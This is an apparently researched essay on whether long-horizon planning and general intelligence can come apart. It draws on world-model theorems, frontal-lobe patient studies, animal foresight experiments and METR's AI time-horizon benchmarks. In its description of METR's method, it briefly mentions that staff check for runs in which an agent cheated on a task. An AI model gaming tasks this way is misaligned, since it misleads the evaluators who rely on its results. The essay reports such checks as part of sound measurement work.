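Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in an artificial environment with 20 states, 5 actions and random transition probabilities. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, ranging from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, and then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

For the most experienced agents, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, then hardly improved, reaching 0.031 at depth 600. For the least experienced agents, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, since deeper goals can't reveal knowledge an agent never had. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked well for agents that did well on average. Nayebi (2026) later proved a version of the theorem that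 needs only a low average failure rate, in *What Capable Agents Must Know*.

The experiment is a fair test of whether the method can recover a world model, but not of whether agents acquire one, because the researchers built an explicit world model into every agent and the agents planned with it. A more informative experiment would use agents with no built-in model and compare those that had learned to handle deep goals with those that hadn't.

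### Randomness and hidden information

Real agents often choose partly at random and rarely see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, but only under certain conditions.

The proof for agents that choose at random requires a failure rate below one half. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the green and red buttons backs the likelier result half the time, so it always does at least half as well as the best robot, but we can't learn anything about the screw from its choices. The lesson about unreliable agents therefore depends on assuming that the agent doesn't randomise. A robot that never randomises needs an accurate model for deep goals even if its failure rate is 0.9, whereas one that tosses coins can do much better on these bets with no model. Cifuentes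 attributes the one-half limit to the two-way bets, so bets with more options might lower it. In Nayebi's version, which also covers random choices, part of the allowed error comes from the agent's failures, and that part doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper.

The extension to hidden information holds only if the goals refer to the real state of the environment rather than to what the agent can see. Suppose the robot's sensors give the same reading everywhere. It can still achieve the screw-turning goals by pressing the right button and then moving at random, because it will reach the screw eventually and there is no deadline. It might never know that it had succeeded. Cifuentes points out that the robot reasons only at the first step, where it has to judge which outcome is more likely. If delays counted against the robot, the result might no longer hold. If the goals referred only to what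 the sensors show, a perfect robot in this environment wouldn't need to know anything about it.

So the goals in the proof test knowledge of odds much more than skill at planning. We usually call a task long-horizon because early choices limit later ones. Here, the robot makes one important choice at the start and then repeats the same action, and no attempt affects the chances of the next. Goal depth is therefore a poor measure of how hard a real plan is. Signing a lease and then running a shop for a year involves far less repetition, but an early mistake can cause trouble later in many more ways.

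Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to handle only a much smaller set of goals. The original bets involve an enormous number of sequences, because 20 successes in 50 attempts can come in many orders. Each new bet involves just two, such as three successes in a row or a single failure. If a perfect robot prefers to bet on three successes, the screw must come free more than about 68% of the time. For agents that don't randomise and have a failure rate below one half, the error shrinks faster as the goals get deeper.

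### From knowing an environment to general intelligence

The theorem's strongest support for linking planning to general intelligence comes from these small sets of goals. Even if an agent is trained only on simple bets about screws and buttons, once its choices contain all the transition probabilities, they contain enough information to work out the best plan for any goal in that environment. Richens and colleagues suggest this could explain how an agent trained on simple tasks can do others it has never practised. It also gives some support to Yudkowsky's prediction that training on hard problems will produce more general ability than the problems need.

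"Any goal in that environment" may not cover much, though, since the environment in the experiment had 20 states. An agent that could achieve every possible goal on a chessboard, such as losing in exactly forty moves with its king in a corner, would know everything about how chess pieces move, but its knowledge wouldn't extend beyond chess. The theorem implies that such a planner must know its domain thoroughly, which people who think a planner can be limited to one domain already accept.

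The theorem also requires the agent to do well at a set of goals that tests each transition, so pursuing one very long goal is not enough. The imaginary shop planner's only goal is to make a profit, and it may never need to know how often customers who drop a jar of chutney offer to pay for it. Nayebi states the general principle that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. He also proves that when the tests fall into separate blocks, doing well at them favours keeping the information for each block separate, which sounds rather like Fodor's modules.

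An agent may have enough information to achieve a new goal and still be unable to use it. For example, an agent could choose its actions from a huge table that lists the right button for every bet. An outsider could recover an accurate world model from the table, but the agent would make no predictions and couldn't answer a question about an unlisted goal. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent plans with it. Using a complete model can also be extremely hard, as Bylander's result about classical planning shows.

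Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any realistic agent meets the theorem's conditions at great depth. They consider agents that choose actions based only on the current state and goal, with no memory of what happened before. If such an agent is less than perfect, then for any failure rate below 1, some goal is deep enough to make the agent exceed that rate. For example, an agent that does one step 99% as well as possible and has to repeat it 300 times may achieve only about 5% of the best possible success rate.

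They conclude that we should expect an agent to know some parts of its environment accurately and others poorly. In one test, an agent had to navigate a maze with 625 states. They first identified the parts of the maze where the agent's choices implied accurate estimates, and put a key and a door there. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper in parts that had failed this check, the agent moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. It used the same planning method in both tasks, so the difference came from what it knew. This is close to what people mean by a domain-bound planner, except that the agent's competence varied within a single maze.

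The method can check a transition only if somebody already knows its true probability or has a good estimate, which is easy to get in an artificial maze but hard in a shop. A shop described by just 200 yes-or-no facts would have about 10^60 possible states, too many to check, so practical models have to leave out most of this detail. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that researchers still use "world model" loosely, and that a model can represent different parts of the world at different levels of detail, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions.

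The theorem also assumes that no action makes a state permanently unreachable and that probabilities stay fixed. Running a shop breaks both assumptions. The robot can always return to the stiff screw, but a shop can't repeat its first lease to learn how landlords react, and bankruptcy would make many states permanently unreachable. Prices, laws and customers' tastes change, so last year's probabilities may be wrong this year.

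Richens and colleagues expect more realistic environments to place even stronger demands on an agent. That is plausible, since an agent with incomplete information has more to work out. But it won't be true everywhere, because an agent whose sensors always give the same reading may need to know less. Nobody has yet proved a version of the theorem for a setting as messy as a shop.

### New goals and new environments

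The imaginary shop planner has only one goal, but it has to keep making a profit when the world changes. An earlier theorem by two of the same researchers fits this situation better. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what an agent must know to keep making good decisions after its environment changes.

Their example is a doctor who uses patients' symptoms and medical history to judge how much danger they are in. The doctor moves to a ward where every patient has already had a certain treatment, which cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't retrain by making random decisions and seeing who gets worse. To judge the new patients well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms, not just which symptoms went with which outcomes on the old ward.

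The theorem shows that if an agent makes the best decisions after every change in a very large set, an outsider can use those decisions to recover the causal relationships among everything that affects its success. If its decisions are slightly worse, the outsider can recover those relationships approximately. Exceptions occur only in environments with very finely balanced probabilities. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* explains the intuition that, to succeed despite changes, the agent must know how the direct causes of success work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on.

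For the shop planner, profit depends on sales, sales depend on how many people walk past, and that depends on the weather, the bus timetable and the cup final. To cope with any change to any of these, the planner would need to know how each one affects the next. Even with only one goal, it would need a wide range of knowledge, though only about what affects profit and how. The theorem does not imply that the planner could do unrelated things, such as play football or read a novel.

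The 2024 theorem also has strict conditions. The agent must cope with changes to everything that affects success, including changes that will never happen in any town, and an agent that copes with fewer changes needs less causal knowledge. The theorem also assumes that the agent is told what has changed. This makes its task easier, so an agent that has to find out for itself needs to know at least as much. The most serious limit is that the proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as the doctor's assessment of risk, while almost everything a shopkeeper does affects the shop. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this limit. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) report in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the result to series of decisions that do affect the environment.

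Richens and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose that whenever the faulty machine's motor overheats, its fan has also stopped, and that the robot can't control the fan directly. To plan for any goal involving this machine, the robot needs to know only how often each action leads to a hot motor and a stopped fan. It doesn't need to know whether the fan stops because the motor is hot or the motor gets hot because the fan has stopped. Now suppose somebody installs a fan that never stops. The motor will stay cool if the stopped fan was causing the overheating, but it will overheat as before if the overheating was stopping the fan. The robot can predict which will happen only if it knows which caused which.

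A planner could therefore plan well for every goal in one environment and still fail when that environment changes. The stability of the environment matters at least as much as the length of the project. A long project in a stable setting may take less causal knowledge than a short one whose rules keep changing. A franchise company's standard lease and approved suppliers help partly by keeping the setting stable.

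Often nobody tells a planner which environment it is in, and Yamin and colleagues proved that it then needs memory. For example, cheese shops in two towns might have the same stock and the same money in the bank on a Friday evening. In one town, most Saturday customers are tourists who buy small gifts, while in the other they are locals who buy cheese for the week. The best order for Saturday therefore differs, but the planner can't tell which town it is in from what it sees that evening. To do nearly as well as possible in both towns, it must have kept information from earlier weeks that distinguishes them.

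## Whether planning and general intelligence come apart in people and animals

Theorems can show what information a good planner must have, but not what other abilities it must have. Psychologists have studied that question in people and animals. If planning and general intelligence were a single ability, nobody could lose one and keep the other, and people good at one would be good at the other.

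### Patients who pass the tests but can't run their lives

EVR was a 35-year-old accountant with a steady career and a long marriage when surgeons removed a brain tumour and part of his frontal lobes. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described his case in 1985. According to Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, EVR lost work because he had become unreliable and disorganised. He went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, his marriage ended, and he eventually had to move in with his parents. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more. Yet his IQ was above 130. Newstead, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, report that he also scored highly on tests of executive function, the ability to organise and control one's own thinking.

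In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio later described a patient with a very similar history, whom he called Elliot. When Elliot had to sort a client's documents, he understood them and knew how to sort them. But he might spend the rest of the day reading one of them, carefully and intelligently, or a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort by date or by size. He did the individual steps well, but he spent so long on some of them that he didn't finish the job.

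EVR also kept his knowledge of how the world works. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave him written problems about social situations, and he could list options and predict their consequences about as well as healthy people. But in his own life he couldn't settle on a sensible option and stick to it.

Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, tested three people with frontal injuries on tasks closer to everyday life. In one, the patients had 15 minutes to divide between six simple jobs, with a few rules about order and timing. In the other, they ran errands on a shopping street, such as buying a loaf of bread, under rules such as not entering a shop except to buy something. All three scored well on tests of intelligence, language and perception, and two also did well on standard tests of frontal lobe function. But all three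 did badly on the open-ended tasks, typically by spending too long on one job.

Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients formed intentions normally but couldn't recall them after a delay unless something around them served as a reminder. Someone renovating a kitchen has to recall intentions without reminders all the time, such as remembering to ring the electrician on Thursday when nothing in the room suggests it.

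Later studies found related problems in other patients with damage to the area EVR had lost. In the studies Schneider and Koenigs review, patients had trouble making a workable plan to save money. In a simulated search for a flat, they took longer than healthy people and found fewer suitable ones. When asked to imagine events in their own futures, they chose nearer events than healthy people did. Unlike EVR, one group also had trouble thinking of ways out of awkward situations, such as having no money to pay a restaurant bill. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* describes an architect with damage further forward who scored average or better on a wide range of tests but could no longer produce designs and had to retire.

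But the clearest cases are few and old. Newstead and colleagues searched for everything written about people who do well on tests after frontal damage but badly in everyday life. They found 28 documents. Only seven were case studies, and six of those were from before 2000. Much of the recent literature repeats the same few cases. Doctors also tend to write up patients because the contrast between their test scores and their everyday lives is so striking, so EVR's case is evidence that this can happen after frontal damage, but not of how often it does.

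### Did the intelligence tests miss something?

The psychologist John Duncan explained patients like these differently. As *Binet's Error* summarises his view, ordinary IQ tests measure both crystallised intelligence, which is what a person has already learned, such as vocabulary, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Duncan argued that the frontal lobes are responsible for fluid intelligence, so an accountant could lose much of it and still get a high IQ score from stored knowledge. In 1995 he and two colleagues reported that three patients with frontal lobe damage and high conventional IQs scored more than 20 points lower on a test of fluid intelligence.

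Duncan also found that people with frontal damage show "goal neglect". They can understand, remember and repeat an instruction and still not act on it. If he is right, these patients have lost an important part of general intelligence, so they aren't evidence that planning can fail while general intelligence survives.

Roca, Parr and colleagues, including Duncan, tested this explanation in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (2010). They gave 44 patients and 33 healthy people a fluid intelligence test made of shapes and patterns. The patients averaged 91 and the healthy people 104. They then checked whether patients still did worse than healthy people with the same fluid intelligence. If they didn't, the loss of fluid intelligence could explain the whole problem. A second experiment used 21 of the patients and 25 new healthy volunteers.

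The task most like everyday planning was the Hotel task, a more realistic version of Shallice and Burgess's six jobs. Participants had 15 minutes to try five jobs, including making up bills and sorting coins, and had to remember to press a button at two set times to open and close the garage doors. None of the jobs could be finished in the time, so the ideal was to spend three minutes on each. The score was the number of seconds over or under three minutes, added up across the five jobs. Someone who spent the full 15 minutes on one job would score 1,440.

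| Test | Patients | Healthy people | Do patients still do worse at equal fluid intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cards by a changing rule (errors) | 12.9 | 8.0 | No clear difference |
| Listing words by first letter (words) | 34 | 42 | No clear difference |
| Gambling task (safe minus risky choices) | −1 | 14 | No clear difference |
| Explaining proverbs (out of 3) | 1.8 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Spotting social blunders (out of 20) | 17.5 | 19.1 | Yes |
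| Hotel (seconds from ideal) | 585 | 319 | Yes |

Duncan's explanation therefore works for several standard tests, but not for the test that most resembles organizing a day's activities. The gambling result is surprising because psychologists developed that task to capture the poor decisions of patients like EVR. Players draw from four decks of cards and must gradually learn that two of them lose money in the long run. But only eight of the patients in the second experiment had any damage in the area that EVR had lost, so Roca and colleagues could easily have missed an effect specific to that area.

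The "no clear difference" results also call for caution. The gap in listing words narrowly missed statistical significance, and *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* reports that a gap on this test remained after the same adjustment in another group of frontal patients. Researchers disagree about whether frontal damage lowers fluid intelligence at all. One study found no link between frontal damage and scores on a pattern-completion test, according to *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence*. But *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) found that low fluid intelligence scores came largely from patients with damage to the right frontal lobe, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain Area Necessary for Fluid Intelligence Identified*.

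The Hotel result has held up better. In *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (2022), Smith, Pinasco and colleagues gave a version with three jobs in nine minutes to 32 patients with damage in various parts of the brain and 30 healthy people. The patients missed the ideal by 335 seconds on average, compared with 158 for the healthy people. The patients' fluid intelligence was also 11 points lower, but a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that this difference explains only about a quarter of the gap in Hotel performance.

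Smith and colleagues also tested whether one missing ability explained all such failures. They added a test of decisions in lifelike stories and a test of how hard people found it to switch tasks after a long time on one. Patients did worse than healthy people on both, and fluid intelligence again couldn't explain the difference. But patients who did badly on one of the three tests often did fine on the others, and the worst-affected patients had damage in many different parts of the brain. Smith and colleagues concluded that lifelike tasks combine so many mental processes that almost any damage can disrupt them. This counts against the idea that the brain has a single planning centre, although with only 32 patients the study could have missed a modest link between the tests.

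None of these tests is fully long-horizon. The Hotel task takes 15 minutes, and sorting the coins badly doesn't make the bills any harder. The task measures whether people keep the overall goal in mind while working on part of it. People also need to do this in long projects, and EVR's bankruptcy and lost jobs suggest what happens over years when they can't.

### Running an imaginary town

Studies of healthy people can use longer and messier tasks. In the late 1970s, the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues asked 48 people individually to act as mayor of Lohhausen, a small town simulated on a computer. Each mayor governed for ten simulated years over eight two-hour sessions. The simulation had about 2,000 variables for things such as housing, taxes, jobs and the town's watch factory. The researchers told the mayors to look after the town's well-being, but didn't give them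 more exact goals or explain how the variables were connected. The mayors had to ask questions, decide what mattered and deal with the delayed effects of their decisions.

Some mayors made the town prosper and others ruined it, but their scores on intelligence tests didn't predict which mayors would succeed. Dörner found that the less successful ones often jumped from one subject to another when a problem became difficult, or concentrated on a single matter and neglected the rest of the town. This looks a little like Elliot's behavior with his documents, although the mayors' brains were healthy.

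Lohhausen is a fairly good imitation of a messy long-horizon task, so the result would be important if it held generally. But with 48 people, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true one of almost 0.3, on a scale from 0, where one score is no help in predicting the other, to 1, where it predicts the other exactly. Each mayor also ran the town only once, so luck added noise to the scores, which makes real connections harder to detect. The messiness of the task may also affect the correlation. In 1981 Wiebke Putz-Osterloh and Gerd Lüer had students manage a simulated tailor's shop. Intelligence scores predicted success when the students had a diagram of how the parts of the business were connected, but not when they had to find out for themselves how it worked.

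*Complex problem solving and intelligence*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Matthias Stadler and colleagues, combined 47 studies of this kind with more than 13,000 participants. The average correlation between intelligence and success in the simulations was 0.43. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 64 out of 100 people with above-average intelligence scores would also be above average in the simulations. Intelligence would account for about 19% of the variation in people's success (0.43 squared). Better measurement would probably raise these figures, since errors in either score weaken the correlation.

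So the zero correlation in Lohhausen isn't typical, and more intelligent people tend to handle complicated systems better. The link was strongest in newer tests, though, which use several small simulations instead of one large one. These tests give more reliable scores, but each simulation takes only a few minutes and has a handful of variables, so the tests are also more like ordinary intelligence tests and less like running a town.

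With a correlation of 0.43, many people could be intelligent but poor at managing complicated systems, or the reverse. The correlation can't show whether managing such systems requires general intelligence, because everyone in these studies had general intelligence in the relevant sense. They could all speak a language, learn a new job and find their way around a strange town. IQ measures differences between such people. Similarly, heart size is probably unrelated to chess skill among healthy adults, but people still need hearts to play chess. Even a correlation of zero would therefore have left the main question open, and a correlation of 1 wouldn't have settled it for machines.

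### Racetracks and chessboards

A study of gamblers gives a more dramatic example of skill without a high IQ. For *A Day at the Races* (1986), Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker recruited 30 men who had regularly attended harness races for years. They asked the men to predict from published records which horses the betting public would favour when a race started. Fourteen did this so well that Ceci and Liker classed them as experts. The experts and the other 16 had about the same average IQ, around 100.

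Ceci and Liker then had each man compare 50 pairs of imaginary horses, and worked out from his answers how he used the information. The experts combined many facts and let the importance of each depend on the others. For example, a slow time might count for less if the horse had run wide around the bends. IQ hardly predicted how complex a man's reasoning was, and experts with low IQs reasoned about horses in more complex ways than non-experts with high IQs.

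Douglas Detterman and Kathleen Spry replied in *Is It Smart to Play the Horses?* (1988) that the study couldn't support such a strong conclusion, because the sample was small and unusual and nobody knew how reliable the measure of complex reasoning was. With 14 experts, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, a range that includes the average Stadler and colleagues found for simulations. The study still shows that a man with a below-average IQ can become very good at something complicated. But the men were predicting odds, not planning, and they got a result every half hour or so for years, which is far more practice than anyone gets at starting businesses.

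Chess involves planning, so if learning it trained a general planning ability, it should help with other things. In 2016 Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies of chess lessons in schools, with over 5,000 pupils. Pupils who had lessons did about a third of a standard deviation better than the others in mathematics, reading and other mental tests. But almost none of the studies gave the other pupils an equally novel activity, so the gains could have come from enthusiasm or extra attention. In their 2017 review, *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet found that better-designed studies tended to show smaller benefits. John Jerrim and colleagues reported a trial in 100 English primary schools in 2016, and found that 30 hours of chess lessons made no difference to pupils' mathematics a year later.

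These pupils were beginners, and perhaps only strong chess players learn anything general about planning. Josef Unterrainer and colleagues compared experienced players with non-players on a puzzle of moving coloured balls between pegs in as few moves as possible. The players did better in their 2006 study but not in a second study in 2011. Even if the advantage is real, it may arise because people who already plan well are more likely to take up chess and stay with it.

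Human expertise therefore seems to transfer little, which fits the idea that planning skill can stay within one domain. But that doesn't mean a mind could have that skill and nothing else. A chess player learned the rules from someone's explanation and studied openings from books. A racegoer had to read the form, understand how a bad draw or an injury would affect a horse, and guess what other gamblers would think. People may need general intelligence to acquire a planning skill even if they need very little of it to use that skill. Chess machines acquired the skill without general intelligence, so it isn't required for a game with fixed rules and unlimited practice. We can't learn from studies of people whether a machine could also learn to run a shop without it.

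### Birds that provide for tomorrow

Animals are a better test in one respect, because some appear to plan without anything like human general intelligence. Western scrub-jays, which belong to the crow family, hide food and come back for it later. Caroline Raby and colleagues reported an experiment with eight of them in *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays* (2007). Over six days, each bird woke up on alternate mornings in a room where it got breakfast and a room where it didn't. One evening, without warning, the birds could hide pine nuts in either room. They put about three times as many in the room where they hadn't been given breakfast. In a second experiment, the jays always got peanuts in one room in the morning and dog biscuits in the other, and they tended to store in each room the food they didn't get there.

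Since the birds had never been able to hide food in these rooms before, they couldn't have been repeating something that had worked. But Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis suggested simpler explanations in 2008. The jays might tend to store food in places they associate with hunger, or to spread each type of food around, without imagining the next morning. And even if they did plan for breakfast, jays evolved to hide food, so the experiment shows foresight in only one domain.

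Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath chose tasks that avoid this last objection, since wild ravens don't use tools or barter. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), five ravens learned to open a box of food by dropping a stone into it, and to swap a bottle cap for food. Later, when the box or trading partner was absent, the experimenters offered a tray with the stone or the cap among useless objects. The ravens usually took the right object and used it when the chance came, including in nearly nine out of ten trials with a 17-hour wait. They also often passed up a small piece of food on the tray to take the tool that would later get them better food.

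Critics, including Suddendorf, pointed out that the stone and the cap had repeatedly brought the ravens food during training, whereas the other objects hadn't. A raven might take the stone because it had come to like stones. In 2018 Johan Lind showed with a computer simulation that a simple learning rule could produce much the same choices. Under this rule, an object that has led to food becomes attractive in itself, so the animal doesn't need to imagine the future.

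In a 2020 experiment with New Caledonian crows, Markus Boeckle and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the birds simply liked useful objects. The crows saw one of two devices, chose from five objects five minutes later, and got access to the device ten minutes after that. They chose the right tool for the device they had seen. The tools for both devices had been useful before, so a general liking for useful objects couldn't explain their choice. This is better evidence that the crows were preparing for a particular event, although that event was only ten minutes away.

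Beavers and squirrels have far longer horizons. A dam can last for years, and a nut buried in October may feed a squirrel in February. In the 1960s the Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson found that young beavers raised without adults still built dams. When he played the sound of running water through a loudspeaker, beavers piled material on it, though no water was escaping there. Around the same time Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised squirrels alone, on liquid food and without any soil. The first time they had nuts, they scraped at the bare floor, pushed the nuts down with their noses and patted non-existent earth over them.

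These animals provide for the future without working out what will happen. Natural selection has done that work for them, much as NASA's engineers did for Remote Agent. The loudspeaker experiment shows that the beaver has no plan, or at least that it doesn't check whether its dam is doing any good. An observer who saw only the finished dam could easily conclude that the beaver had planned it.

Birds that show more flexible foresight seem to be clever in other ways too. In 2020 Simone Pika and colleagues gave eight young ravens a broad set of tests of memory, quantities, cause and effect, and communication that other researchers had used on apes. By four months old, the ravens did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans on most of the tests. This is only weak evidence that flexible planning and broad ability go together across species, because researchers mostly look for planning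 in animals they already consider clever.

In all these experiments, a bird makes one choice and benefits from it within a day. Running a cheese shop requires planning much further ahead. Some animals prepare for needs months away without planning, and some may really plan hours ahead, but there is no clear case of an animal that can plan a long project and do little else.

### A separable skill and a separable faculty

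The patients are the strongest evidence that planning and general intelligence can be separated, but they show only that broad ability isn't sufficient for planning. EVR had wide knowledge, good reasoning and an excellent memory, yet he couldn't run his life. People who think a planner could be confined to one domain need evidence that broad ability isn't necessary, such as a patient who had lost most other abilities but could still run a business for a year. None of these studies describes such a patient.

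Planning is a separable skill if someone can lose it, or never acquire it, while staying capable in most other ways. It is a separable faculty if some part of the mind could plan without most of the rest. The patient cases and, more weakly, the simulation studies suggest that planning is a separable skill. Smith and colleagues' results suggest that it isn't a separable faculty, at least in people, because lifelike tasks seem to draw on much of the brain and people can fail at them in many ways.

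That is a fact about human brains, which engineers don't have to copy. A machine might plan with parts that have no equivalent in a person, as MuZero does. But EVR's case doesn't prove that planning is a module that could be built on its own.

The patients tell us more about the opposite kind of machine, one that knows a great deal but can't see a project through, like Richard Ngo's imagined AI scientist. People like Elliot show that such a mind is possible. The deficit may also be quite small. Smith and colleagues mention an earlier study in which patients did better on the Hotel task when they heard an occasional tone, which was meant to remind them of the overall goal and carried no information about hotels.

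## Whether AI systems' skill at long tasks carries over between domains

If long-horizon planning is a single general ability, AI systems should gain it in every domain at about the same time, so a model that learns to manage a week of programming should also get better at managing a week of legal work. If each domain needs its own planning skill, a model could improve at one for years without improving at the other. This is easier to test in AI models than in people, because researchers can give one model tasks from many domains and compare dozens of models released over several years.

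The test is imperfect because a model might plan well and still fail in some domain for another reason, just as a good project manager might fail in Milan because they don't speak Italian. Unrelated abilities can also improve together because AI companies work on all of them at once and keep using more computing power.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of the evidence comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon because benchmark scores were hard to relate to real work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take humans.

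METR first pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. If two people take one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR's staff check for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped "logistic" curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those chances of success.

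A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks also cover too few domains for this horizon to make GPT-5 a two-hour AGI in Ngo's sense.

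METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces. It treats solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. This rule makes working time a better indicator of how much a task's steps depend on each other.

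The exact horizons are uncertain. METR usually ignores people's failed attempts when estimating them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for these attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changes how long they take to double. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

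METR's measurements are least certain for the longest tasks. The set of tasks that it enlarged in January 2026 included 31 that took people eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the method's designers. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, within the range where METR had mostly estimated task lengths. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), declined to take that number literally and doubted that the measure would still make sense for work lasting weeks. In May, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

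### Nine benchmarks in 2025

In July 2025 METR checked whether other domains followed the same pattern. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimates horizons from published scores on nine existing benchmarks. When a benchmark had only an overall score for each model, the researchers assumed that success fell with task length as it does on METR's own tasks, then worked out which horizon would give that score. They warned that the result for any one benchmark was noisy.

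| Kind of task | 50% horizon, as METR estimated it in July 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest maths and programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not comparable, because METR used another method | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not measured |

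Models that could do an hour or two of programming could manage only a minute or two of clicking around a screen. A gap of 40 to 100 times is five to seven doublings, or about two years at four months per doubling, which matches METR's own estimate of the delay. If models keep improving at the same rate on both kinds of task, they will stay about two years behind on screen tasks, and the ratio between the two horizons will not shrink.

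Poor planning may not have been the cause. Inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined in the paper that introduced OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks. A model that misses the button can't show how well it plans. But models also did badly on WebArena, which lets them read a web page's underlying structure instead of a picture of it, so inaccurate clicking probably isn't the whole explanation.

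On the video questions, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos shorter than two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The questions about the longer videos didn't take many more steps to answer. Extra minutes seem to make a task much harder only when they add steps that have to go right, so it matters how we measure length.

The similar growth rates are some evidence for a shared ability, though the same companies were improving the same models on all these tasks. The comparison left out most kinds of work. METR pointed out that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks hardly tested the main skills of either. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easier for companies to train models on similar tasks.

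### Tasks that need judgement

Progress on METR's usual kind of task was faster by late 2026. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year. From 2019 to 2025, horizons had doubled about every seven months, slightly more than tripling each year. But models were weaker at tasks that need judgement and don't give clear, fast feedback.

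For the update, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, which METR's researchers then scored. In another, models rated philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a grade of "borderline above the bar" for test design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These results are hard to reconcile, though perhaps a design could pass the bar and still not be worth using. The grades do suggest that models are getting better at designing tests, even if their designs aren't yet good.

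AI companies find it harder to train models on such tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A computer can run a program or check a proof thousands of times a day, but it may take a year to learn whether a research project was worth starting. This fits the earlier expectation that domain-bound planners will appear first where practice is easy to get.

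Poor judgement is a separate problem from difficulty with long tasks, though. Someone can rate a philosophical argument in a few minutes, so a model that does it badly isn't failing because the task is long. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests another short judgement by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Across 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing.

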